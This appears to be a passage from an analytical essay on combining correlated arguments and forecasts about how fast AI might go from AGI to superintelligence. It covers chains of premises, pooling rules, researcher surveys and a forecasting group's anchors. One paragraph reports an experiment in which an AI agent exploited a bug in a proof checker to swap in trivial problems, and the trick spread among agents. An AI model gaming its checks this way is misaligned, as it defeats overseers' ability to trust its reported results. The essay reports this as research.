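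Erdil and Besiroglu considered arguments both for and against explosive growth, which is better, but their counts of three arguments and nine obstacles don't measure how likely it is either. They list land, energy and physical capital as one obstacle, but could easily have listed three. They also describe three kinds of regulation: limits on large training runs, bans on AI in certain jobs, and restrictions on the use of data. Listing these separately would lengthen the list without making explosive growth any less likely. If somebody then gave each kind the 20% assigned to regulation as a whole, and treated the three as independent, the chance that regulation prevents explosive growth would appear to rise from 20% to 49%.

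### When dependence makes evidence stronger

Varied evidence is usually better than repeated evidence, but there are exceptions. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in the early 2000s that two results from one instrument can support a claim more than two results from different instruments. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable. A reliable instrument always gives the right answer. An unreliable one answers independently at random each time, with a 25% chance of "yes" whether or not the claim is true.

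| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "yes" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| "Yes" from two different instruments | 0.16 | 0.04 | 4 |
| "Yes" twice from one instrument | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 |

An instrument that was only guessing would probably not have given "yes" twice, so the second "yes" makes it more likely that the instrument works, which also makes the first "yes" more convincing. With two instruments, the second result gives no information about whether the first instrument is reliable. A second "yes" from the same instrument adds this extra support only because an unreliable instrument makes a new guess each time. If it repeated its first guess, the second "yes" would add nothing and the ratio would stay at 2. Running a takeoff model twice with the same faulty assumption is like using an instrument that repeats its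 first guess.

An analogy can behave like an instrument that gives a new random reading each time. An earlier illustration had five established facts, each with a ratio of 3 if it bears on AI and a 30% chance of bearing on it. When their relevance was independent, the combined ratio was 4.5. If the facts are instead all relevant or all irrelevant, with a 30% chance that they are relevant, the combined ratio is only slightly lower, at 4.2. With ten facts, the shared analogy gives the higher ratio, 26 against 21, because coincidence is an unlikely explanation for so many facts fitting, which makes the analogy more credible.

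But those figures assume that irrelevant facts would point towards easy improvement only 60% of the time. If somebody searched the history of evolution for facts that fit, it is no surprise that ten of them agree, and their agreement gives no reason to trust the analogy. We should count such agreement as evidence for a shared analogy only if people chose the facts before knowing which way they pointed.

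### Weighing the groups

In practice, it is better to start with common factors than with a guess at ρ:

1. State the claim exactly, and write down which unknown quantities each argument depends on.
2. Group the arguments that depend on the same unknown. Set aside any that matter only if another argument succeeds.
3. Give each group one likelihood ratio, by asking how probable the whole group would be if the claim were true and if it were false. If that is too hard, take the ratio of a typical argument and use the effective number as the exponent.
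4. Repeat the calculation with different values of ρ to see whether the conclusion survives.

AI Impacts lists arguments that AGI will arrive in a large jump. Five of them depend on intelligence being simple, and three depend on AI replacing people all at once. The figures in the table are based on the same invented ratio of 1.5 for each argument, the same prior of 5%, and the assumption that the two groups are independent.

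| ρ within each group | Effective number, simplicity | Effective number, replacement | Combined ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 26 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 11% |

The arguments in each group have so much in common that values of ρ below 0.3 are hard to defend. If ρ is at least 0.3, the posterior lies between 11% and 22%, and the exact correlation matters less than the strength of the arguments. With ρ at 0.5, lowering the typical ratio from 1.5 to 1.2 would reduce the posterior from 16% to 9%, and raising the ratio to 2 would increase the posterior to 32%.

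The groups may also be linked to each other. For example, AI Impacts' replies in both groups use the same survey, so a reader whose ratio of 1.5 already accounts for those replies should expect an error in the survey to affect both groups. To see how much this matters, she can calculate the posterior twice, once assuming the survey is sound and once assuming it missed many jumps, changing the prior and both groups each time. If the results are far apart, she would learn more from checking the survey than from collecting a twelfth argument.

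## Chains of premises, alternative routes, and one strong argument against many weak ones

If one argument on AI Impacts' list fails, the others still count for something. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is less forgiving, because it has three premises and the loss of any one of them is fatal. It is a chain, and the probability that every step of a chain holds is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

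Suppose a chain has five steps, each with an illustrative probability of 80%. If the steps are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the first step has a probability of 80% and each later step has a probability of 90% given that the earlier ones hold, the probability is 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or 52%.

Other cases consist of alternative routes, only one of which has to work. The chance that at least one works is 1 minus the chance that they all fail. The table compares five steps that are each 80% likely to hold with five routes that are each 20% likely to work.

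| | All five steps hold | At least one of five routes works |
|---|---|---|
| They always succeed or fail together | 80% | 20% |
| Independent | 33% | 67% |
| No two steps ever fail together, and no two routes ever work together | 0% | 100% |

Positive correlation makes a chain of premises more likely to hold, but it makes a set of alternative routes less likely to include at least one success, because the successes cluster in the same futures, where one would have been enough. Explosive growth requires escaping all nine of Erdil and Besiroglu's obstacles, which is a chain, so correlation between the obstacles raised the chance of explosive growth.

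If the steps are together enough to cause an outcome, the product is a minimum for the outcome's probability, since the outcome might also happen in another way. If each step is necessary but something else is needed too, the product is a maximum. Many bad estimates come from treating a minimum or a maximum as the probability itself.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, shows how a list of stages can make almost anything look improbable, including things that go on to happen. Its example is a forecast that the election forecaster Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, which made his overall chance at most about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's method then implied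 a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance. His likelier mistake was to keep the later stages at 50% even on the assumption that Trump had passed the earlier ones. In an invented example, a candidate has a 10% chance of being strong and a 90% chance of being weak. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a weak one has a 45% chance. At the start, the candidate's chance of passing any given stage is about 50%. But a candidate who has passed four stages is probably strong, and has a 59% chance of passing the last two. The chance of passing all six was 6% from the start, about four times the result of multiplying six 50% chances.

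Silver knew about conditional probabilities, but Arbital explains that imagining four surprising successes changes people's minds much less than seeing them. People also choose middling probabilities. If the right probability for each of ten steps is 95%, the whole chain has a 60% chance, but a cautious reader who gives each step 80% gets 11%. Some stages may turn out to be unnecessary, as Silver's sixth did when Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, and a sceptic who wants a lower estimate can always add another stage.

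Yudkowsky calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology" and says he has never used it. That goes too far, because the product rule is a theorem, and an outcome with five necessary steps needs all five whether or not anyone lists them. The errors come from assigning wrong probabilities and from treating unnecessary steps as necessary. A forecaster can look for both by also estimating the outcome directly and finding which step accounts for any large difference.

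### Leaving steps out

The opposite error makes an outcome look too likely. In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses an example from Hanson, who listed ten conditions for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) to be worth paying for. Hanson gave each condition a probability between 50% and 80%. If all ten were at 80%, the chance of them all holding would be 11%. If one were actually one in 100,000 and the rest stayed at 80%, that chance would fall to about one in 750,000. A condition that Hanson had never thought of could lower it just as much.

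Karnofsky expects such mistakes to favour unusual plans, because overlooking conditions and assigning overly high probabilities both make a plan look better than it is. Overlooking an alternative route makes a plan look worse, so the error can go in either direction.

### Chalmers's argument for a singularity

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an explicit chain. Chalmers, a philosopher, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

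1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He qualifies every premise with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of desire to build such machines, and deliberate prevention.

Someone could easily make the first premise look weak by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in only one route to AI. One of Chalmers's arguments for the premise is that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be AI. If a sceptic gives these steps 90%, 40% and 90%, their product, 32%, is only the chance of AI by emulation. Chalmers also considers machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming, though he doubts the last.

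The first two premises are also linked. AI leads to AI+ if people built it by a method they can easily improve. Better emulation of a brain doesn't produce a better brain, whereas a better learning algorithm may well produce a better AI. The second premise is therefore more probable if AI arrives through machine learning than through emulation.

The third premise contains a long chain of its own, in which each machine designs a successor that is more intelligent by at least a fixed amount. Chalmers notes that the chain can be finite, with perhaps 100 steps. If 100 steps were independent and each had a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be 37%. At 95% each, it would be 0.6%. But the steps are far from independent, because they all rest on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability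 to design intelligent systems. If this has held for 50 generations, it will probably hold for the next.

It makes more sense to divide the premise by the ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent machines may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish. If a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement will never exceed about 21%. Thorstad, who names Chalmers among the leading defenders of the hypothesis, directs most of his objections at this premise. Researchers estimate r to try to measure how quickly returns diminish.

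The phrase "absent defeaters" shows how an argument can omit a step. A hostile account of one of Chalmers's talks, on the website of the think tank IEET, took the phrase to cover "anything that may get in the way of any of the above". Chalmers rejects that reading because it would make his conclusion almost trivial. But his conclusion is still conditional under his own narrower definition, so anyone who wants a forecast has to account for the chance that no defeater occurs.

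Chalmers's argument supports a forecast of a one-year takeoff only if it is combined with a premise about how long the transition from AGI to superintelligence takes. Once AGI exists, his first premise is already true. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI+ then has a 90% chance of following within decades, AI++ has a 70% chance of following AI+, and there is an 80% chance of no defeaters given both. Superintelligence then has about a 50% chance of arriving within some decades. If a transition of this kind has a 40% chance of taking less than a year, the chance of superintelligence within a year of AGI is about 20%.

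### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

If the proportionality thesis fails, superintelligence might still arrive by another route. Genewein and colleagues describe four. Developers could scale up computing power, models and data. They could develop a fundamentally different kind of AI. Many AGIs could work together as a collective more capable than any of its members. Or AI could improve itself recursively. The paper's definition of superintelligence is demanding, since the system must outperform thousands of human experts working together for years.

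The paper also lists seven frictions that could slow or stop progress. The table shows which routes each friction would affect. It follows the paper's discussion, with some judgement where the paper doesn't link a friction to a particular route.

| Friction | Scaling | New paradigms | Collectives | Recursive improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs short | Yes | | | Yes |
| Money, chips or energy run short | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
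| Current neural networks reach a ceiling | Yes | | | |
| Research gets harder | | Yes | | Yes |
| AI can't form new concepts from raw data | Yes | | | Yes |
| Nobody can measure superhuman ability well | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Governments or companies slow AI down | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six of the seven frictions affect more than one route. Among the technical ones, a shortage of resources affects the most routes. A collective needs more chips and power for every member it adds, and AI that does its own research still has to train models and run experiments. Even a new paradigm may need a costly large-scale trial before anyone can tell how good it is.

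The measurement problem could also affect several routes, because systems under pressure to score well find flaws in the scoring. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents tried to report it. Recursive improvement guided by such a checker would produce AI that is better at fooling the checker.

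To see what these links cost, suppose that each route has a 30% chance of leading to superintelligence within some period. With four independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Now suppose instead that there is an even chance that chips, energy and money remain plentiful. Each route has a 55% chance of success if they do and a 5% chance if they don't, which still averages 30%. The chance of at least one success is then

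0.5 × (1 − 0.45⁴) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.95⁴) = 57%

which is what 2.4 independent routes would provide. All of these figures are invented.

Some of the counters to these frictions depend on the same resources. Keeping computer chips improving at their usual exponential rate takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if AI can do research, an 18-fold increase in researchers might take little more than a year, because effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. But part of that growth comes from rising investment. If investment stopped rising, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year by their figures for better hardware and software, and the same increase would take nearly two years. A shortage of money would therefore hurt the scaling route and also weaken the reply that AI can make up for research getting harder.

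Some links between the routes make superintelligence more likely. If scaling stalls, developers will probably put more effort into new paradigms. If scaling has a 50% chance of success and new paradigms have a 30% chance overall, but 40% if scaling fails, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%, compared with 65% if they were independent. Progress on one route may also speed up another, so two routes that are each too weak alone could succeed together, as the software and chip loops did in the earlier example. A limit on the ability of individual systems would affect collectives least, since a million AGIs of ordinary human ability might outperform any human organisation.

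Lists of routes can be abused in the same way as lists of stages. People are reluctant to give anything a very low probability, so an enthusiast can list ten routes, ask for 10% on each, and arrive at a 65% chance that at least one will work. If each deserved only 2%, the chance would be 18%. Which routes count also depends on the claim. All four routes lead to superintelligence eventually, but only those that could get there within a year count towards a one-year takeoff.

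### Many weak arguments and cluster thinking

Some people prefer not to rely on long chains of premises, since a chain can fail at any step. Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who once worked for GiveWell, used to look for one relatively strong argument on each important question, including the risks from AI. His views kept changing as new evidence came in. People who seemed to judge such questions better than he did were relying on many weak arguments, and he decided to do the same.

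Sinick's main example is the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises a person's earnings. He gives six weak arguments for it and supposes that each has a 50% chance of being outweighed by its counterarguments. If the arguments are independent, the chance that all six fail is only 1.6%. He was only about 90% confident in the claim, partly because some counterarguments apply to more than one argument.

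The 1.6% figure rests on treating the arguments as alternative routes, any one of which would establish the conclusion if it survived. A weak argument that survives only makes the conclusion more likely. If three of the six survive, and each has an invented likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they raise a 50% probability to 77%. Weak arguments may also share a cause. An investor might want to back a start-up because its industry is growing, colleagues like it and talented people are joining it, when a bubble is causing all three.

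Karnofsky defends a related method that he calls cluster thinking. In sequence thinking, a person combines every consideration in one model and accepts whatever it implies. A cluster thinker considers the decision from several perspectives, reaches a conclusion from each, and limits the influence of the uncertain ones. For instance, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising. A perspective gets more weight if it is more robust, which means roughly that its conclusion is more likely to survive more information and a better model.

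One of Karnofsky's reasons is that good forecasting systems combine several models and don't let an uncertain one dominate the rest. He quotes Silver, who worries when his forecasts differ radically from his competitors'. Silver's remark predates the six stages. Karnofsky adds that in a quantitative system, a component that differs from the others by a factor of ten billion probably contains a coding error.

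But he claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, and explicitly does not claim that it leads to correct beliefs. A government could use it to decide to prepare for a fast takeoff without settling how likely one is. Limiting the weight of any one argument also matters most when the argument involves an enormous possible payoff. A probability can't exceed 100%, so an uncertain model of takeoff is less able to outweigh all the other arguments.

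The best reply to both men is that a correct causal model should outweigh any number of surface analogies. If an almanac predicts a total eclipse at noon tomorrow, thousands of past bright noons are no reason to doubt it, because the astronomer's model explains why those were bright and why tomorrow's will be different. Karnofsky largely accepts this. He writes that a sufficiently robust calculation should settle the matter under either method, as it does in parts of science and engineering, and he even thinks the world needs more sequence thinking. The disagreement is therefore about how robust a particular model is.

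### A feedback model against four regularities

Suppose a feedback model of AI research gives a 90% chance that superintelligence will follow AGI within a year. Four historical regularities count against this forecast: research usually gets harder, spurts of rapid growth usually end early, large technological jumps are rare, and complex projects usually move at the pace of their slowest part. Suppose also that each regularity has a likelihood ratio of 1/1.5, and that a reader thinks the model has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, she would start from 50% and then adjust for the regularities.

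A reader who accepts the model's answer will say 90%, while one who counts perspectives will find four against one and expect a slow takeoff. The formula for an argument's soundness gives answers between these, depending on how the regularities relate to the model.

| | Regularities independent | Regularities worth only two independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| They are separate evidence even if the model is sound | 32% | 51% |
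| A sound model already accounts for them | 53% | 60% |

In the first row, she averages 90% and 50% to get 70%, then applies the regularities to the result. In the second, she applies them only to the case where the model is unsound, and assumes they don't change her trust in the model.

The right row depends on what the model contains. The feedback model already includes r, so the regularity about research getting harder belongs in the second row. If the model has no term for slow experiments, the regularity about the slowest parts is separate evidence, and probably also a reason to trust the model less.

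Her 50% trust in the model already limits its influence. If the model's forecast rose from 90% to 99.99%, the answer would rise only from 53% to 58%. A further cap on that influence would count the same doubt twice, unless it reflected some additional weakness.

There could be good reasons to trust the model less. Estimates of r lie on both sides of the threshold, so a modest change in the inputs can reverse the forecast. Recursive improvement has no precedent, as Genewein and colleagues point out, so nobody has been able to check such a model against a past case. Lower trust would also be fair if the model's builders had adjusted it until it gave the answer they expected, or if it failed to reproduce recent progress.

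The strangeness of the conclusion is a poor reason to discount the model, although Karnofsky does demand more robustness from arguments with stranger implications. A reader who has given the conclusion a low prior because it is strange shouldn't penalise the model for that again. It also doesn't matter that the regularities outnumber the model, since anybody could split one regularity into three. Many explicit steps aren't a fault in themselves, because an analogy often depends on just as many unstated ones. Whatever standard the reader adopts, she should apply it equally to a detailed model that predicts a slow takeoff.

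Karnofsky advises people whose arguments get little weight to reduce the uncertainty in those arguments, because showing that they contain no obvious flaw isn't enough. Proponents of a feedback model could do this by using it to predict how fast research will go when AI does half of it, before anyone has measured the result. Suppose the prediction has an 80% chance of coming true if the model is sound and a 20% chance if it isn't. If it does come true, the reader's trust in the model should rise from 50% to 80%, and her probability of a one-year takeoff from 53% to 75%.

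## Combining forecasters and models that draw on the same evidence

Few readers can check a feedback model for themselves, so many rely on what better-informed people have concluded. Somebody else's probability is evidence, because she would probably have given a different figure if she had learned different things. If we know where she started, we can work out how strong her evidence was:

likelihood ratio = her odds now / her prior odds

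Suppose a forecaster started with a 10% probability of a one-year takeoff and now gives it 70%. Her odds rose from 1:9 to 7:3, so whatever she learned had a likelihood ratio of 21. A reader who shares her prior, trusts her reasoning and knows nothing else should move to 70% too.

When two forecasters both say 70%, the second forecast may add a great deal or nothing, depending on how much their evidence overlaps. If they have seen exactly the same evidence, the combined estimate stays at 70%. If their evidence is independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, and the result depends on the prior they share.

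| Shared prior | Ratio behind each forecast | Same information | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Independent information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 70% | 87% | 98% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 70% | 76% | 84% |
| 90% | 0.26 | 70% | 60% | 38% |

In the top row, for example, the independent forecasts multiply the prior odds of 1:9 by 21 twice, which gives 49:1. In the bottom row, each forecaster has found evidence against the claim, and their combined evidence brings its probability below 50%.

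Ten forecasters who have read the same arguments provide less evidence than ten independent ones. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8 (an invented figure), they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Ten forecasts of 70% would then justify raising a prior of 10% to 82%, whereas treating them as independent would give near certainty. Ten careful readers of one argument are still better than one, since any of them might have noticed a mistake, but they can't supply evidence that the argument lacks.

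### Pooling rules

Forecasters seldom state their priors or list what they know, so people usually pool forecasts with a fixed rule. The simplest is the average of the probabilities. Another is the geometric mean of the odds, which is calculated by converting n probabilities to odds, multiplying them, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. Extremizing then moves the pooled probability further from 50% by raising its odds to a power greater than 1.

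Suppose three forecasters give 2%, 20% and 60%. These figures are invented, as are the prior and the power in the table.

| Rule | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 27% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 16% |
| The same, extremized away from 50% with a = 1.5 | 8% |
| The same, extremized away from a prior of 5% with a = 1.5 | 28% |

The arithmetic mean suits cases where one forecaster has the right model but we don't know which one. The formula for an argument that may be unsound uses the same kind of average, combining what the argument implies with what we would believe without it. The geometric mean treats the forecasts as noisy readings of the same evidence, so the noise partly cancels and the evidence counts only once.

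The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence consistently. If forecasters at 10% and 50% both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, they move to 25% and 75%. The probability implied by the geometric mean of their odds then rises from 25% to 50%, as Bayes' rule requires. The average of their probabilities rises from 30% to 50%, but Bayes' rule would take it to 56%. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (2020) explains that when people share a prior, averaging their probabilities cannot in general match Bayesian updating.

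Extremizing assumes that the forecasters have partly separate information. Ornstein, in *Aggregating Forecasts*, argues that three forecasts of 75% probably justify more than 75%. From even prior odds, each forecaster must have found a ratio of 3, and three independent ratios of 3 would give 27:1, or 96%. A version that works with any prior is

pooled odds = prior odds × (geometric mean of odds / prior odds)^a

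Here a is the effective number of forecasters. If a is 1, the prior cancels out, which makes the plain geometric mean convenient when nobody knows the prior. If a is more than 1, the prior can determine whether the adjustment raises or lowers the pooled forecast, as the last two rows of the table show. Many people's prior for a fast takeoff is well below 50%, so the usual practice of extremizing away from 50% could push their pooled forecast the wrong way.

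The geometric mean of odds beat both the average and the median in two large tests, one of which used resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A 1978 experiment found little difference, perhaps because its probabilities were too moderate for the choice of rule to matter. Ville Satopää and colleagues found that extremizing worked best with values of a between about 1.2 and 3.9. That range is wide, and a value fitted to old questions may not suit new ones. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tentatively recommends extremizing, based on a 2021 argument by Neyman and Roughgarden that also gives a way to set a. It is more tentative about extremizing away from a historical rate, and suggests this only where that rate has been fairly constant.

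All this evidence comes from questions that have resolved. Takeoff has no resolved cases and no agreed prior, so the plain geometric mean is the safer default for people who have mostly read the same material. A forecaster with private information, such as unpublished results from an AI company, could justify a larger a.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers the same questions about an intelligence explosion since 2016. For the 2023 survey, it emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 of them (15%) responded. About 300 people answered each of the three questions on takeoff.

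AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of the three questions. The first described an argument that, if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and asked how likely respondents found this argument "to be broadly correct". The other two assumed that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a stricter standard than AGI. One asked whether technological progress would then increase dramatically, "e.g. by a factor of ten", and the other whether there would be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions".

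| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Dramatically faster progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Vastly better AI within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Vastly better AI within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Respondents disagreed deeply, which the medians do not show. In 2023, 29% gave the argument more than a 60% chance of being broadly correct, while 47% gave it 40% or less. The 2016 figures in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) were almost the same, at 29% and 50%.

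The last question comes closest to asking about superintelligence soon after AGI, but its definition of "vastly better" included AI that is only vastly cheaper. An AI that matched people at a hundredth of the cost might count, so the 10% could be too high for superintelligence in the stricter sense. The question format may have lowered the answers, since the takeoff questions all ask for probabilities by fixed years. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task, people who gave probabilities for fixed years put the date with a 50% chance 34 years away, while people who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

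Forecasts of when such machines will arrive have changed much more than forecasts of what happens afterwards. The even-chance date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives 2042 for the fourth survey. AI Impacts ran that survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, with 1,580 respondents in the analysis. These dates also depend on how the answers are pooled. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves, and Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement.

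Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' forecast for the arrival of AI moved 14 years earlier, while their median takeoff estimates hardly changed. They apparently didn't treat evidence that AI would arrive sooner as evidence that it would then improve faster. Someone who cites earlier arrival forecasts as growing support for a fast takeoff is confusing when AI will arrive with how fast it will improve afterward.

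Three hundred answers give a fairly precise median for this group, but they aren't 300 independent pieces of evidence. With a correlation of 0.3, a figure invented for illustration, they would be equivalent to 3.3 independent answers, and surveying another 3,000 people would barely raise that number. Grace and colleagues also caution that the respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The fourth survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who are the most likely to have separate information, because those companies publish less than they used to.

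Other surveys use stronger definitions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, defined an intelligence explosion as a process that leads to growth in AI capabilities "beyond our comprehension". A researcher could expect progress to become ten times faster without expecting an intelligence explosion in this sense, so it would be a mistake to pool answers based on the two definitions.

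### Forecasting platforms and expert panels

Metaculus has asked how many months will pass between the first AGI and the first superintelligence. Answers to this question estimate the length of takeoff directly, unlike the difference between separate forecasts of when each will arrive.

| | AGI | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future 1 | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| Future 2 | 2030 | 2038 | 8 years |
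| Future 3 | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
| Median | 2030 | 2038 | 1 year |

The median dates are eight years apart, although the median gap is one year. Asking about the gap directly avoids this problem, but the site can't score answers until AGI exists. Until then, forecasters get no feedback, and those who mainly want a good score have little reason to work hard on the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel of AI experts, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. It asked them what share of the panel would later say that slow and rapid scenarios for AI progress each fitted best by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* gives the average expert's answers as 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one. The Institute first reported such figures as ordinary probabilities, then corrected its report after readers objected.

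The 23% is a forecast of the share of the panel that will call progress rapid, which is different from the probability that progress will be rapid. Someone certain that 2030 will be ambiguous, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, would answer 23% while giving no chance to a clearly rapid outcome. The scenarios also describe progress up to 2030 and don't specify how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence. We therefore can't use the 23% as a probability of fast takeoff or pool it with the AI Impacts medians.

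### The AI Futures Project's three anchors

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, combines forecasts from models as well as from people. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) estimates when an AI company will have an "automated coder", meaning AI that the company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to stop using one or the other for coding. The group's model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder would take, and the group has three ways of making that estimate, called anchors.

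| Anchor | What it extrapolates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks | How long a coding task AI can complete, measured by METR in human working time | Nobody knows what length an automated coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough |
| Coding speed-up | How many times faster AI makes engineers | Current values rest largely on staff surveys and judgement |
| Revenue | Yearly revenue of the leading AI developer, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index | Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power serves customers |

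A simple version of the speed-up anchor starts from Kokotajlo's estimates that AI now makes engineers twice as fast, that the speed-up's excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Using the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported and a doubling time of three and a half months gives nine months instead. Using METR's lowest figure of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and his five-month doubling time gives almost four years.

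All three anchors gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they did so "independently", and he became slightly more confident as a result. But they are independent only in part, because each anchor estimates how much ability is needed and the model converts this into a date using one shared trend:

years to wait = (ability needed − ability now) / yearly growth

The model can measure ability on Epoch's index, which stood at 161 in August and was growing by 15 points a year. If the anchors put the automated coder at 185, 188 and 191 points (invented thresholds), it would arrive in 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 years. If growth fell to 10 points a year, it would take 2.4, 2.7 and 3.0 years. The anchors would still agree, but all three original dates would be too early. Their agreement is therefore evidence about the threshold, but almost none about whether the trend will continue.

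The measurements are partly independent. Engineers who overestimate how much AI helps them would distort the speed-up anchor but not METR's tests, and a price cut would affect only revenue. The speed-up and revenue measurements have also diverged too far to be readings of exactly the same thing. According to a comment quoted by Second Thoughts, the speed-up was at 17% of its predicted value and revenue at 80% in the group's earlier check of its predictions.

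The thresholds are a weaker part of the case, because the same few people chose them. If revenue grows sixfold a year, the middle of the group's range, then raising the guess at the revenue needed tenfold would delay the date by about 15 months. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing its figures, but admits that its existing views may have subconsciously biased it. One member, Eli Lifland, had already seen the simple speed-up model's results when he set his inputs for that anchor.

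The forecasters aren't independent either. Kokotajlo arrived at his doubling time of five months partly by deferring to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. If half of Kokotajlo's estimate came from Lifland's, a simple average of their two estimates would give Lifland's view three quarters of the weight. Even so, their forecasts remain well apart, which Lifland called "somewhat concerning" when a reader pointed it out. Since the two have access to much the same evidence, the gap probably reflects different priors or different judgements about how to use that evidence.

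The anchors forecast when takeoff might begin. Another part of the model determines how long it lasts, and agreement between the anchors doesn't test that part. According to the Japanese technology editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the group's December 2025 model put the automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. Those dates are just over three years apart, though this may not be the typical gap.

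In August the group added the time needed to train each new model, which slowed the modelled takeoff somewhat. Lifland then made his personal forecast faster than the model's, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip research and production. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, corrected for the same omission by capping the takeoff in many of his simulations at two, five or ten years. He also gave a quarter of them a minimum of six months to allow for unforeseen delays. These corrections are judgements about one shared model, so three similar takeoff forecasts from the group would be much weaker evidence than three from separate models.

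Separate models can share inputs too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds a software-driven explosion in 49% of simulations and attributes 45% of the uncertainty to one input, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. Pooling this result with another model that uses the same estimate of that rate would not reduce that part of the uncertainty.

### One report and many changed forecasts

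The group published a newer update in November 2026. Its title, as cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi links the update to METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic. He thinks the group went too far, and puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In a podcast around the same time, Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months.

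Several prominent forecasters thus updated in the same direction within weeks. If they were all responding to METR's report, a reader who has already taken the report into account should update very little on their reactions. Their reactions do show how strong the evidence looks to people who know the subject. thezvi argues that the evidence shouldn't have seemed so strong, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace and METR mostly confirmed it. The report's likelihood ratio would then be close to 1 for a reader who had already believed the companies.

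### Track record as a weight

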